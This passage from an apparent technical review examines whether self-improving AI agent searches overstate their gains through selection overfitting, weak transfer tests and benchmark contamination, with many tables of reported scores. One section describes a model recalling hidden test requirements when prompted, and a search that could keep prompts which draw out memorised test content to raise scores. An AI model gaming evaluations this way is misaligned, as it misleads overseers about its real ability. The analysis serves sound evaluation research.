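| 2023 | Test after the search | Smaller gain |
| 2025 | Test after the search | Larger gain |

Lange and colleagues chart the scores and discuss the differences between years only in words. They suggest that the 2023 gain was smaller because the base model had seen those questions in training, which left less room for improvement. They interpret the larger gain on the 2025 questions as evidence that the agent generalises to recent problems.

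The 2024 score needed this check. If 75 equally good agents each had a 30% chance of solving every question, the standard error of each agent's score over 90 answers would be 4.8 points, and the highest-scoring agent would score about 12 points too high. Real questions vary in difficulty, which probably made the excess smaller.

The gains on both other years are good evidence that the search found a real improvement. The winning agent's design also makes this plausible, because generating three solutions from different points of view, reviewing each one, and then combining them should help with many kinds of mathematics question. The difference between the years' gains is much weaker evidence of contamination. If two agents get different results on 30% of questions, the gain measured on one year's 30 questions has a standard error of 10 points. The 2023 and 2025 gains could easily differ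 by that much without any contamination.

### Public and private contest scores

Programming contests already separate the data used for selection from the data used for reporting. In the contests behind ALE-Bench, competitors develop a program using public test cases, and the organisers rank the final programs on private ones. Lange and colleagues used the same split on ten problems. They started from programs that another AI agent had written, ran ShinkaEvolve for 50 generations guided by the public score, and reported the private score of the program with the best public score. The scores improved by about 2.3% on average.

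To look for overfitting, they also ran the five best public scorers for each problem on the private cases and took the highest private score. This raised the average only from 1923.5 to 1927.0, and they concluded that there was no significant evidence of overfitting. This check is weak because the search had selected all five programs for their public scores, so all five could be overfitted to about the same degree. The result does show that choosing by public score did almost as well as choosing the best of the five by private score. A test for overfitting would compare the gain over the starting program on the public cases with the gain on the private ones.

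Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, came closer to that test. They collected 121 runs from four open-source searches, ShinkaEvolve among them, using five language models and 100 steps per run. (AlphaEvolve itself was not one of the four.) The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten problems from ALE-Bench. For the contest problems, they took the programs that had successively set the best public score in a run and scored them again on the private cases. They could compare the starting program with the final one for 30 combinations of search and problem:

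| Search | Combinations scored | Private rating rose | Private rating fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 30 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

Only nine of the 30 final programs had a better private rating than the program their search started from. In another nine, the public score rose while the private rating fell, which Pelleriti and colleagues count as overfitting. By the counts in their table, three of the four searches (OpenEvolve, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, though they write that two did.

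Six of the nine losses were below 70 rating points, and two of those were 3 points or less, which is hardly overfitting. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Since the programs in Lange and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,900 points, losses of that size suggest that the programs failed badly on many private cases, rather than being tuned slightly too closely to the public ones. Some programs with unchanged ratings may also have improved slightly, because a rating depends on where a program would have placed in the contest, and a slightly better score may not change its place.

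The searches also produced different results on the same problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. On another, three of the four searches lost points. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the choice of problem predicts overfitting better than the choice of search. This conclusion is tentative because there are at most ten problems per search, which is also too few to rank the four searches by how much they overfit. The table does show that a rising public score is an unreliable sign of a better program.

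### New algorithms or better constants

On the mathematical problems, the evaluator checks the construction itself, so Pelleriti and colleagues instead asked whether a rising score came from a new algorithm or from adjusting the numbers in an existing one, such as a step size or the number of restarts.

To separate the two, they took 36 programs from the middle of various runs and froze everything except a few numerical constants, typically six. They then searched for better values using Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning settings with few trials, and gave each program 24 trials. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score the original run eventually reached, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run on a geometry problem finished at 0.521, but one of its intermediate programs scored 0.886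 after tuning.

The constructions are still valid, and the best of 24 trials needs no correction for luck on a problem like this, just as the 48-term multiplication method needed none. But the tuning results affect what we can conclude about the search from its score. In these runs, the later steps mostly achieved what a tuning method that needs little compute could have achieved with an earlier program. The earlier steps may still have produced real discoveries, since the tuning started from programs the search had already partly developed.

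The edits support the same conclusion. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label every edit, and adjusting constants was the most common type. Replacing a core part of the algorithm was less common but had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score. The odds ratio was highest, at 3.6, for edits that added or removed an external software library, but that figure rests on only 104 edits, and the model's labels for this type agreed poorly with a human's. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the search added were lines it had previously deleted, so a run of 100 steps contains fewer than 100 separate ideas.

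A valid construction is poor evidence that one search method is better than another, because a single run's best score depends heavily on chance. For each of 36 moments when a run had set a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. If one search reaches a record and another just misses it, the record is still valid, but a second run of each could reverse their order. Comparing the methods requires several runs of each, even when the evaluator checks every result perfectly.

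## What transfer to other benchmarks and base models shows

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench Verified left 300 tasks unused, and Zhang and colleagues published no score for those tasks. They ran the final agent on another benchmark and with other base models, and they cite the results as evidence against overfitting. Several other teams make the same argument. The strength of the argument depends on what changed between the search and the test.

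### Changing the tasks, the model or both

| | Base model used in the search | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks used in the search** | The headline result | Tests whether the gain depends on the model. Fit to the tasks can survive |
| **New tasks** | Tests whether the gain depends on the tasks | Tests both at once |

The fresh runs in a transfer test remove run-to-run luck but not the agent's fit to the selection tasks. For example, the agent whose search added an instruction to set the time zone, because six selection tasks failed without it, will probably pass those six tasks again with a newer base model. Its gain will then seem to have transferred. This shows that the newer model needs the instruction too, but not whether the instruction helps with other tasks.

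Only new tasks can reveal this kind of fit, and AIDE²'s external benchmarks tested for it. But a gain on new tasks doesn't measure how much the headline gain is overstated. Suppose a search raises an agent's score by 30 points on its own benchmark, and the finished agent gains 15 points on another. All 30 points may be real if the second benchmark has fewer problems that a better harness can fix. Or 12 of the 30 may be selection leakage, with most of the other 18 carrying over. Researchers need held-out tasks of the same kind as the selection tasks to tell these cases apart.

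A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because a tool that runs the Rust compiler could add many points on Rust exercises and none on Python projects without any overfitting. A clear gain on new tasks rules out the worst case, in which the whole headline gain came from leakage, but it doesn't show how much leakage there was.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine with other base models

Zhang and colleagues put other base models into the starting agent and the final SWE-bench agent, and ran both on the 200 tasks used in the search. They did the same for the final Polyglot agent on the full Polyglot benchmark.

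| Tasks | Base model | Starting agent | Final agent | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 60 |
| SWE-bench, 200 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 81 |
| SWE-bench, 200 | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 20 |
| Polyglot, 225 | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 37 |
| Polyglot, 225 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 3 |
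| Polyglot, 225 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | About 3 |

Sampling error can't easily explain the gains on SWE-bench. If the two agents with o3-mini got different results on a quarter of the 200 tasks, the net gain would have a standard error of about 7 tasks. The actual gain was 20 tasks with o3-mini and 81 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The Polyglot gains are much weaker. If two agents disagree on 15% of 225 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is nearly 6 tasks. A measured gain of three tasks is then compatible with a true change ranging from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 6.

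Zhang and colleagues conclude from both the SWE-bench and the Polyglot results that the improvements "generalize across FMs" (foundation models, their term for base models). This is a fair reading of the SWE-bench results, but on Polyglot almost all of the gain disappeared when a Claude model replaced o3-mini. Both Claude models left about two thirds of the Polyglot tasks unsolved, so there was plenty of room for a gain.

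The final Polyglot agent with o3-mini still solved fewer tasks than the starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search may have mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had with the starting harness but Claude didn't. The SWE-bench agent also seems partly fitted to its model, since it gained 30 and 40 points with the two Claude models but only 10 with o3-mini.

The 40-point gain partly reflects how weak the starting agent was and how badly it suited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as well as how good the search's changes were. With that agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved slightly fewer SWE-bench tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini did. With the final agent, it solved far more than either, so the starting harness was evidently limiting its performance. That harness had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and the second could only show or overwrite a whole file. Zhang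 and colleagues kept it simple on purpose, to give the search something to improve. A comparison with a human-designed harness running the same model would show how much of the gain any competent harness could have produced.

All the SWE-bench scores come from the tasks used to select the final agent, so any fit to Django's conventions would probably also help the agent when it runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Running the same comparison on the 300 unused tasks would also have tested for such a fit.

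### The ADAS agents change places

Hu and colleagues took the three ADAS agents with the highest ARC test scores and ran them on ARC again with three base models other than GPT-3.5:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent for that model | 8.0% | 6.3% | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 38.7% |
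| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3% | 8.3% | 32.3% | 39.7% |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7% | 9.7% | 37.0% | 48.3% |

With every new model, the three agents rank in the reverse of their GPT-3.5 order. With both Claude models, the agent that ranked first with GPT-3.5 scores slightly below the best hand-designed agent. The claim that the discovered agents "consistently outperform" the hand-designed ones is therefore a little too strong.

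Hu and colleagues suggest that the ranking reversed because GPT-3.5 is poor at judging and refining answers and so needs an elaborate feedback mechanism, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. They may be right about the stronger models. But the three GPT-3.5 scores are within a point of each other, and each has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, so there may have been no real ranking to reverse. Choosing the agent with the highest test score was close to picking one of the three at random, and the chosen agent did worst with every other model.

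The third agent's 9-point lead with Claude Sonnet is more impressive, even considering that it is the best of three. But the lead was measured on the same 60 questions used to pick the agent for the list, so part of it may come from a method that suits these particular puzzles.

### Swapping SWE-bench and Polyglot

Zhang and colleagues also ran each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's two final agents on the benchmark used in the other agent's search. In the table, a benchmark's "native" agent is the one whose search used it.

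| Agent from | Tested on | Starting agent | Transferred agent | Native agent | Extra tasks, transferred and native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot, 225 tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33 and 37 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% | 50.0% | 9 and 60 |

The first row is the paper's best evidence that the search found general improvements. Chance can't plausibly account for 33 extra tasks, and no Polyglot task influenced the SWE-bench agent. The transferred agent also compares better with the native agent when the tasks used to select the native agent are excluded. On the other 175 tasks, the native agent solved an estimated 28.6%, almost exactly the transferred agent's score. Searching on Polyglot therefore seems to have brought no advantage over searching on SWE-bench outside the selection tasks.

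In the second row, the transferred agent solved only 9 more tasks than the starting agent, while the native agent solved 60 more. If the transferred and starting agents' results differ on 15% of the tasks, a gain of 9 tasks is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the true gain could be zero.

The difference between the tasks may partly explain why one agent transferred so much better than the other. A SWE-bench agent has to find the right place in a large project and may have to edit several files, while a Polyglot agent mostly writes one file from scratch. A harness that works on large projects should also work on single files, but one developed on single files may lack what large projects require.

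Both tests seem to have changed the base model as well as the tasks, which suggests another explanation. Zhang and colleagues don't say which model they used for the swap, but the starting scores are strong evidence. The 14.2% on Polyglot is the starting agent's score with o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same agent scored 32.0%, so if the SWE-bench agent had used Claude for this test, its 28.9% would have been a loss. It therefore almost certainly ran with o3-mini, although its search had used Claude. The Polyglot agent probably ran on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the 20.0% there is the starting agent's score with that model. With o3-mini, the starting agent scored 23.0%.

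This makes the second row less surprising. The Polyglot agent gained only three tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Polyglot itself, so its small gain with the same model on SWE-bench may have little to do with SWE-bench. The SWE-bench agent helped o3-mini on both benchmarks. All these results are consistent with the SWE-bench agent helping every model tested and the Polyglot agent clearly helping only o3-mini. Two more runs would test this: the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench with o3-mini, and the SWE-bench agent on Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

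Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements reflect "general skill acquisition rather than overfitting". The SWE-bench agent's result on Polyglot supports the claim of general skill, but it doesn't rule out some overfitting as well. The agent could have done this well on Polyglot even if, for example, 20 points of its SWE-bench gain came from general improvement and 10 from overfitting.

In a third experiment, the team ran a search on Polyglot's Python tasks and tested the resulting agent on the benchmark's other languages. Compared with an agent from a search over all the languages, it did slightly better on Python and worse on the rest. In the languages its search had not used, it still did much better than the starting agent and better than aider's own agent.

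Testing in other languages comes closer to a held-out test than swapping the base model does, although the tasks are still exercises from the same site. Exercism offers many of the same exercises in several languages, so some of the new tasks may be old problems in a different syntax. The weaker results in other languages don't necessarily indicate leakage, since some of what helps with Python doesn't help with C++.

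### From maths questions to other questions

Hu and colleagues took the top three agents from the ADAS search on MGSM and ran them on four other benchmarks. They had also run separate searches on two of these, MMLU and DROP, so the transferred agents can be compared with agents found on those benchmarks directly.

| Agent | MGSM (used in the search) | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MMLU | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
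| Best hand-designed agent | 39.0 | 43.6 | 18.0 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture | 53.4 | 69.5 | 31.2 | 62.4 | 70.4 |
| Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop | 50.2 | 64.5 | 30.1 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop | 47.4 | 64.9 | 27.6 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| Native agent | 53.4 | – | – | 69.6 | 79.4 |

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the first agent beat the best hand-designed agent by 25.9 points. Its lead on MGSM, the benchmark used in the search, was 14.4 points. Leakage can't be measured by subtracting the transfer gain from the headline gain, because the result here is minus 11.5 points and a negative amount of leakage makes no sense. The two gains differ mainly because the benchmarks differ. Perhaps when the problems are in English, GPT-3.5 makes more of the mistakes that these agents can correct.

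Luck in selection can't explain the GSM8K result. If the team chose these agents by their MGSM test scores, luck could have added a few points to the MGSM gain but none on GSM8K. The result is weaker evidence that the agents weren't fitted to MGSM, because the three benchmarks are closely related. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, and GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers, so an agent fitted to the way these problems are put together would do well on all three.

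MMLU and DROP are further from the original search. On MMLU, the agent that came first on MGSM scored below all seven hand-designed agents, the second beat all seven, and the third scored below five of them. The three average 64.7%, and the hand-designed agents average 65.0%. Each score has a 95% interval of more than 3 points either way, so this looks like no effect, although Hu and colleagues write that their agents outperform the hand-designed ones in every domain.

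Even the agent from the search on MMLU gained only 3.7 points on that benchmark, so the MGSM agents' weak results there should not be blamed on overfitting to MGSM. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer many of the questions, and a harness could do little about that. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, the MGSM agents gained between 4.6 and 6.1 points, with intervals of less than a point. Although their search had used only arithmetic problems, they achieved a third to almost a half of the gain of the agent from the search on DROP.

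### The Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Lite

Wang and colleagues tested the final agent from their large Huxley-Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, with 300 tasks. Ninety-three of those tasks are also in Verified and so had been used to select the agent. The team therefore reported each score twice, once for all 300 tasks and once for the 207 not in Verified. Subtraction gives the scores on the 93 shared tasks, assuming that both figures come from the same runs.

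| Agent | Base model | 207 new tasks | 93 shared tasks (calculated) | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 64.5% | 44.0% |
| Final agent | GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 68.8% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent (human-designed) | GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 65.6% | 47.6% |
| Final agent | GPT-5 | 48.8% | 76.3% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent (human-designed) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

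With GPT-5 mini, the final agent scored almost 29 points higher on the tasks used to select it than on new ones. This gap doesn't by itself show severe overfitting, because the starting agent, which no search had selected, has an even larger one. The tasks used for selection are probably easier because they passed the screening for Verified.

The gains are the better comparison. The final agent gained 5.3 points on the new tasks and 4.3 on the shared ones, so there is no sign of overstatement. But those gains amount to only 11 new tasks and 4 shared ones, and a comparison this rough could easily miss an overstatement of 5 points. The gain on the new tasks is about two standard errors if the two agents' results differ on 15% of them. Lite and Verified also draw on the same collection of projects, so an agent fitted to those projects would keep its advantage on Lite.

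Wang and colleagues then changed both the tasks and the base model, replacing GPT-5 mini with the stronger GPT-5. They call the result human-level performance because it matched the best officially checked entry on the Lite leaderboard. The final agent led that entry by one task out of 207, or two out of 300. More importantly, that entry was SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the two systems differ in their base models as well as their harnesses. Telling how much of the higher score came from the search and how much from GPT-5 would require the starting agent's score with GPT-5, but the team reports that agent's Lite scores only with GPT-5 mini.

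The test on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent tasks, also lacks a score for the starting agent to compare with the final agent's. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, the final agent scored 27.0% on the benchmark's Lite version, ahead of the previous leaderboard best of 24.7%.

### MemoHarness and very small test sets

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of transfers in *MemoHarness*, with three searches, six other benchmarks and six other base models. Their search edits the prompts, tools, memory and other parts of a harness, and stores every attempt at its search tasks with a diagnosis of what went wrong. Before starting a new task, the finished agent looks up similar past attempts and adjusts its harness. It receives no feedback on the new task, and the store stays fixed.

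The searches used GPT-5.3-Codex as the base model, and the team kept it for the tests on new benchmarks. They compared each finished harness with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, which served as the untuned baseline:

| Harness | MMMLU | HumanEvalFix | StrongReject | Reasoning Gym (easy) | LawBench | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.8 | 100 | 87.9 | 94.7 | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| From Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 84.8 | 100 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
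| From FinanceAgent (financial analysis) | 81.8 | 100 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| From LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 87.9 | 100 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 66.9 | 70.6 |

Of the 18 comparisons, eight show a gain, nine show no change and one shows a small loss. Huang and colleagues call this "selective" transfer, which is a more careful description than most teams give but may still be too generous. They don't state how many questions they used from each benchmark, but the scores suggest very few. On MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, scores of 81.8%, 84.8% and 87.9% match 27, 28 and 29 correct answers out of 33. On SWE-bench Pro, 70.6% and 76.5% match 12 and 13 tasks out of 17.

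If those are the true sizes, the 5.9-point gain on SWE-bench Pro amounts to a single task. All three harnesses also gained the equivalent of one prompt on StrongReject, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Each search may have found something that helps with refusals, or the baseline may have failed one prompt by chance. HumanEvalFix can't show a gain because the baseline already scored 100%.

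To test other base models, Huang and colleagues ran the harness from the Terminal-Bench search on 18 Terminal-Bench tasks that they had kept out of the search. These tasks are new in the sense used here, though they come from the same benchmark. All six models improved, from 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5. The team reports an average gain of 9.8 points across the held-out models, but this matches the average over all seven models, including the one used in the search. The average for the six held-out models is 10.0 points.

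Ten points is about two tasks out of 18. All six models gained, but they attempted the same 18 tasks with the same harness, so their results aren't independent. If they were, the chance of six gains from a useless harness would be 1 in 64. If the stored experience happened to contain what an agent needs for two of those tasks, every model could gain about 11 points without necessarily gaining anything on another 18 tasks. The agreement between models is fairly good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on GPT-5.3-Codex, but it adds little evidence that the harness would help on other tasks.

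It is also unclear exactly what transferred. The stored attempts came from GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the highest baseline score of the seven models. When a weaker model reads them, it gets some of the stronger model's solutions to similar tasks as well as a better harness. That may be a good way to improve a weaker model, but it doesn't show that the harness design itself works with any model.

### When the base model already knows the new tasks

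A benchmark that the search never used may still be in the base model's training data. The contamination that OpenAI warned of in SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 is just as likely in SWE-bench Lite, whose tasks and fixes also come from public repositories. Removing the 93 shared tasks kept the search's selection tasks out of the Lite score, but GPT-5 mini may still have seen the remaining tasks or their fixes in training.

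Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, measured this kind of contamination directly in four public models that had completed only the first stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, though none of this was in the input. The team counted a question only if the model reproduced its full text, any answer options and the reference answer.

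| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MMLU | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| DROP | 3.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Three of these benchmarks are among those that Hu and colleagues used for transfer, and HumanEvalFix consists of broken versions of HumanEval programs. None of the four models powered any of the agents discussed here, so the table shows how large the problem can be but not how large it was in these experiments. It was probably modest for ADAS on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 solved only 34.9% of the GSM8K questions with a simple prompt for step-by-step reasoning, so it can't have memorized most of the answers in a form it could use. A low percentage in the table doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated, because the model may have memorized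 a question without reproducing it under these conditions.

Subtracting the starting agent's score removes only the help from memory that both agents share. Suppose the model remembers the fixes for 40 of 200 tasks. If both agents use all 40, memory adds 20 points to each score and nothing to the gain. But if the starting agent, which can only overwrite whole files, spoils half of the remembered fixes while the final agent applies them all, memory adds 10 points to the gain. Those points reflect better file handling, but they overstate how much the final agent would gain on unfamiliar tasks. The 40-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include some points of this kind. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench is probably in the training data of base models, and that Polyglot is less likely to be.

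A harness can also affect how much a model recalls. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier audit of Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it listed the four ranges that the hidden tests check.

While solving tasks normally, the model stated a hidden rule of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions and wrote the opening of its reasoning for it, it stated one on 34 of 66. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the numbers are approximate, but the difference is large.

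Because prompts are part of the harness, a search could find one that draws out test content from the model's training data without anyone noticing. For example, a proposer might add a step in which the agent writes down every requirement before it starts. A reviewer would likely approve this as good engineering. But if the benchmark was in the model's training data, the step could also bring out rules from the hidden tests, and the search would keep it because the score rose. The step would also raise the score on a transfer benchmark that was also in the training data. Subtracting the starting agent's score would not remove this part of the gain, because the starting agent lacks the step.

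Contamination can also hide a real improvement. If the starting agent already solves many tasks from memory, the final agent has fewer new tasks left to solve. A small transfer gain on a familiar benchmark is therefore hard to interpret, just as a large one is.

One remedy is to alter the tasks. Qin and colleagues ran two agent models on 89 coding tasks and on versions of the same tasks with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder, which a single agent's scores can't rule out. Running a starting agent and a final agent on both versions would be more informative. A gain from recalling old answers should shrink on the altered tasks, while a gain from a better editing tool should stay about the same.

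The other remedy is to test both the starting agent and the improved agent on tasks written after the base model's training ended. The Huxley-Gödel Machine experiment on SWE-bench-Live used newer tasks but did not test the starting agent on them. VERSE, which also uses newer test tasks, comes closer to meeting both conditions.

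## Experiments that measure the gap directly

Calculating an overstatement requires scoring both the starting agent and the final agent on the selection tasks and on held-out tasks. Most of the searches described so far lack at least one of these four scores. Several experiments from 2026 were designed to collect all four. The most thorough is by Hu and Tang, who tested their formula for the winner's overstatement by running hundreds of complete improvement loops and scoring the results on 600 held-out questions.

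### Twenty rounds of rewriting one instruction

These loops improve a short written instruction and change nothing else about the agent. The starting instruction is one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, a language model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions that the agent answered incorrectly using that instruction, then writes four new versions of it. The loop keeps the best new version if it scores higher than the current instruction on the selection set, a rule known as greedy acceptance. In most runs, the same small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, writes the instructions and answers the questions.

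There are three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they require. In Banking77, it sorts messages from bank customers into 77 types. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems that ADAS used to test transfer.

After some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses and the tests for them, then started a new batch of 336 runs. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes later, when 16 runs had finished. In this batch, the failures shown to the proposer came from a separate pool of 256 questions. Each loop therefore had separate diagnostic, selection and reporting sets, and changing the selection set's size affected only the scoring. A later check found 12 TREC questions whose exact text appeared on both sides of the split, but removing them didn't change the main results.

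The table gives the results of greedy acceptance after 20 rounds, averaged over eight runs:

| Task and model | Held-out gain, 16 selection questions | Held-out gain, 256 | Inflation, 16 | Inflation, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on held-out questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was about 15 points in three of the rows and 10.5 points on Banking77, where it was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.058$). On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points on average, even though the instructions got no better.

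A loop of this kind produces up to 80 candidates. If they were equally good, made independent errors and each answered half of all questions correctly, the best-of-$K$ calculation would give an excess of 30 points on 16 questions and almost 8 points on 256. The measured inflation is lower, which makes sense because the candidates are rewrites of one another and are often worse than the instruction they are meant to replace.

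In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. When candidates were compared on 16 questions, the real lead of a round's winner over the average candidate was 1 to 51% of its measured lead.

The formula's average predictions were accurate in the first round, where its assumptions hold because no decision has yet used the selection set. For changes accepted in that round, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the observed average was 9.1. With 64 questions, it predicted 3.8 points and the observed average was 3.2. It was much less accurate for individual tasks. On TREC with the smaller model and 16 questions, it predicted 5.9 points and the observed figure was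 1.9, though from only six accepted changes. Hu and Tang did this analysis after seeing the runs, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had planned.

### When a larger selection set improves the result

On TREC, the larger selection set made the score more accurate and also led to better instructions, with held-out gains 10.5 points higher for the small model and 6.4 points higher for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, which is no evidence of an improvement.

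A likely reason is that precise scoring helps only if the proposer writes good candidates. In the planned runs, no version of the experiment gained more than 3.6 points on GSM8K on average, even when a larger model wrote the instructions, so the loops probably had few good candidates to recognise. A team can't know in advance whether its proposer will write good candidates, and a larger selection set requires many more evaluations. A loop with 256 questions makes about 20,000, compared with 1,280 for a loop with 16.

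In one exploratory comparison on TREC with 64 questions, Hu and Tang tried to avoid overfitting by drawing new selection questions every round. Over three runs, these loops accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points, while loops with a fixed set accepted 16 and gained 21.3. This fits their prediction that new questions keep letting harmful edits through, but three runs are too few to confirm it.

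### Stricter acceptance rules and PACE

If luck lets bad edits through, an obvious remedy is to ask for more evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, at the 5% level
- select-then-confirm, which checks the winner on a second half of the selection set
- a "Bayes gate", which uses pilot runs to estimate how good proposals usually are and accepts a candidate only if its expected true effect is positive

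None of the alternatives beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions and all four rows of the table pooled, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the results show no benefit from either rule but don't prove harm. On TREC, McNemar's test finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the small model and 12.3 points below with the larger one, because it accepted only two changes in eight runs with the small model and one in eight runs with the larger one. On Banking77 it accepted no changes and scored about as well as the other rules.

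The same rules look better when judged one decision at a time. Hu and Tang replayed individual decisions using fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than that, mainly because it accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions instead of 44%, though more than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. This caution is a disadvantage over a whole run, because a loop that starts from a poor instruction needs to accept its first few large improvements. Greedy acceptance may also be more cautious than it looks when the selection set is reused, because an incumbent's inflated score may keep later candidates from replacing it, a possible effect called lock-in.

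PACE is a stricter rule designed for self-evolving agents. According to Hu and Tang, Shawn (2026) ran a prompt search with small Qwen2.5 models in *PACE*, counted the false and harmful edits that greedy acceptance let through, and replaced greedy acceptance with a test based on betting. The test starts with a wealth of 1. Each time the candidate and the incumbent get different results on a question, the test bets half its current wealth on the candidate, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The test accepts the candidate if the wealth ever reaches 20. When a candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

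This rule is hard to satisfy because a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17, and eight bring it to 26. Two versions of an instruction rarely differ that much on 16 questions. When Hu and Tang included the rule in their replay, it improved held-out accuracy by 0.02 points per decision with 16 questions and by 0.43 with 128. Greedy acceptance lost 0.47 points with 16 questions but gained 0.50 with 128, so the stricter rule did better only with the less reliable 16-question scores.

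PACE's guarantee is also too narrow for a typical search, because it covers only one candidate, fixed in advance and tested on questions that no earlier decision has used. Picking the best of four candidates before testing breaks the first condition, and reusing the selection set breaks the second. Shawn also reported that greedy loops got worse when no real improvements were available. Hu and Tang saw this decline on Banking77 in their exploratory runs, but not in their planned runs.

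### GEPA and MIPROv2

To check that the overstatement wasn't peculiar to their own loop, Hu and Tang also measured it in two published prompt optimisers. GEPA has a model reflect on failures from small batches of training questions, keeps a growing pool of instructions, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions first and then searches among them. In both, the validation set is a selection set. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, with the larger Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer, and each figure is an average of five runs:

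| Optimiser and task | Validation questions | Gain on validation | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
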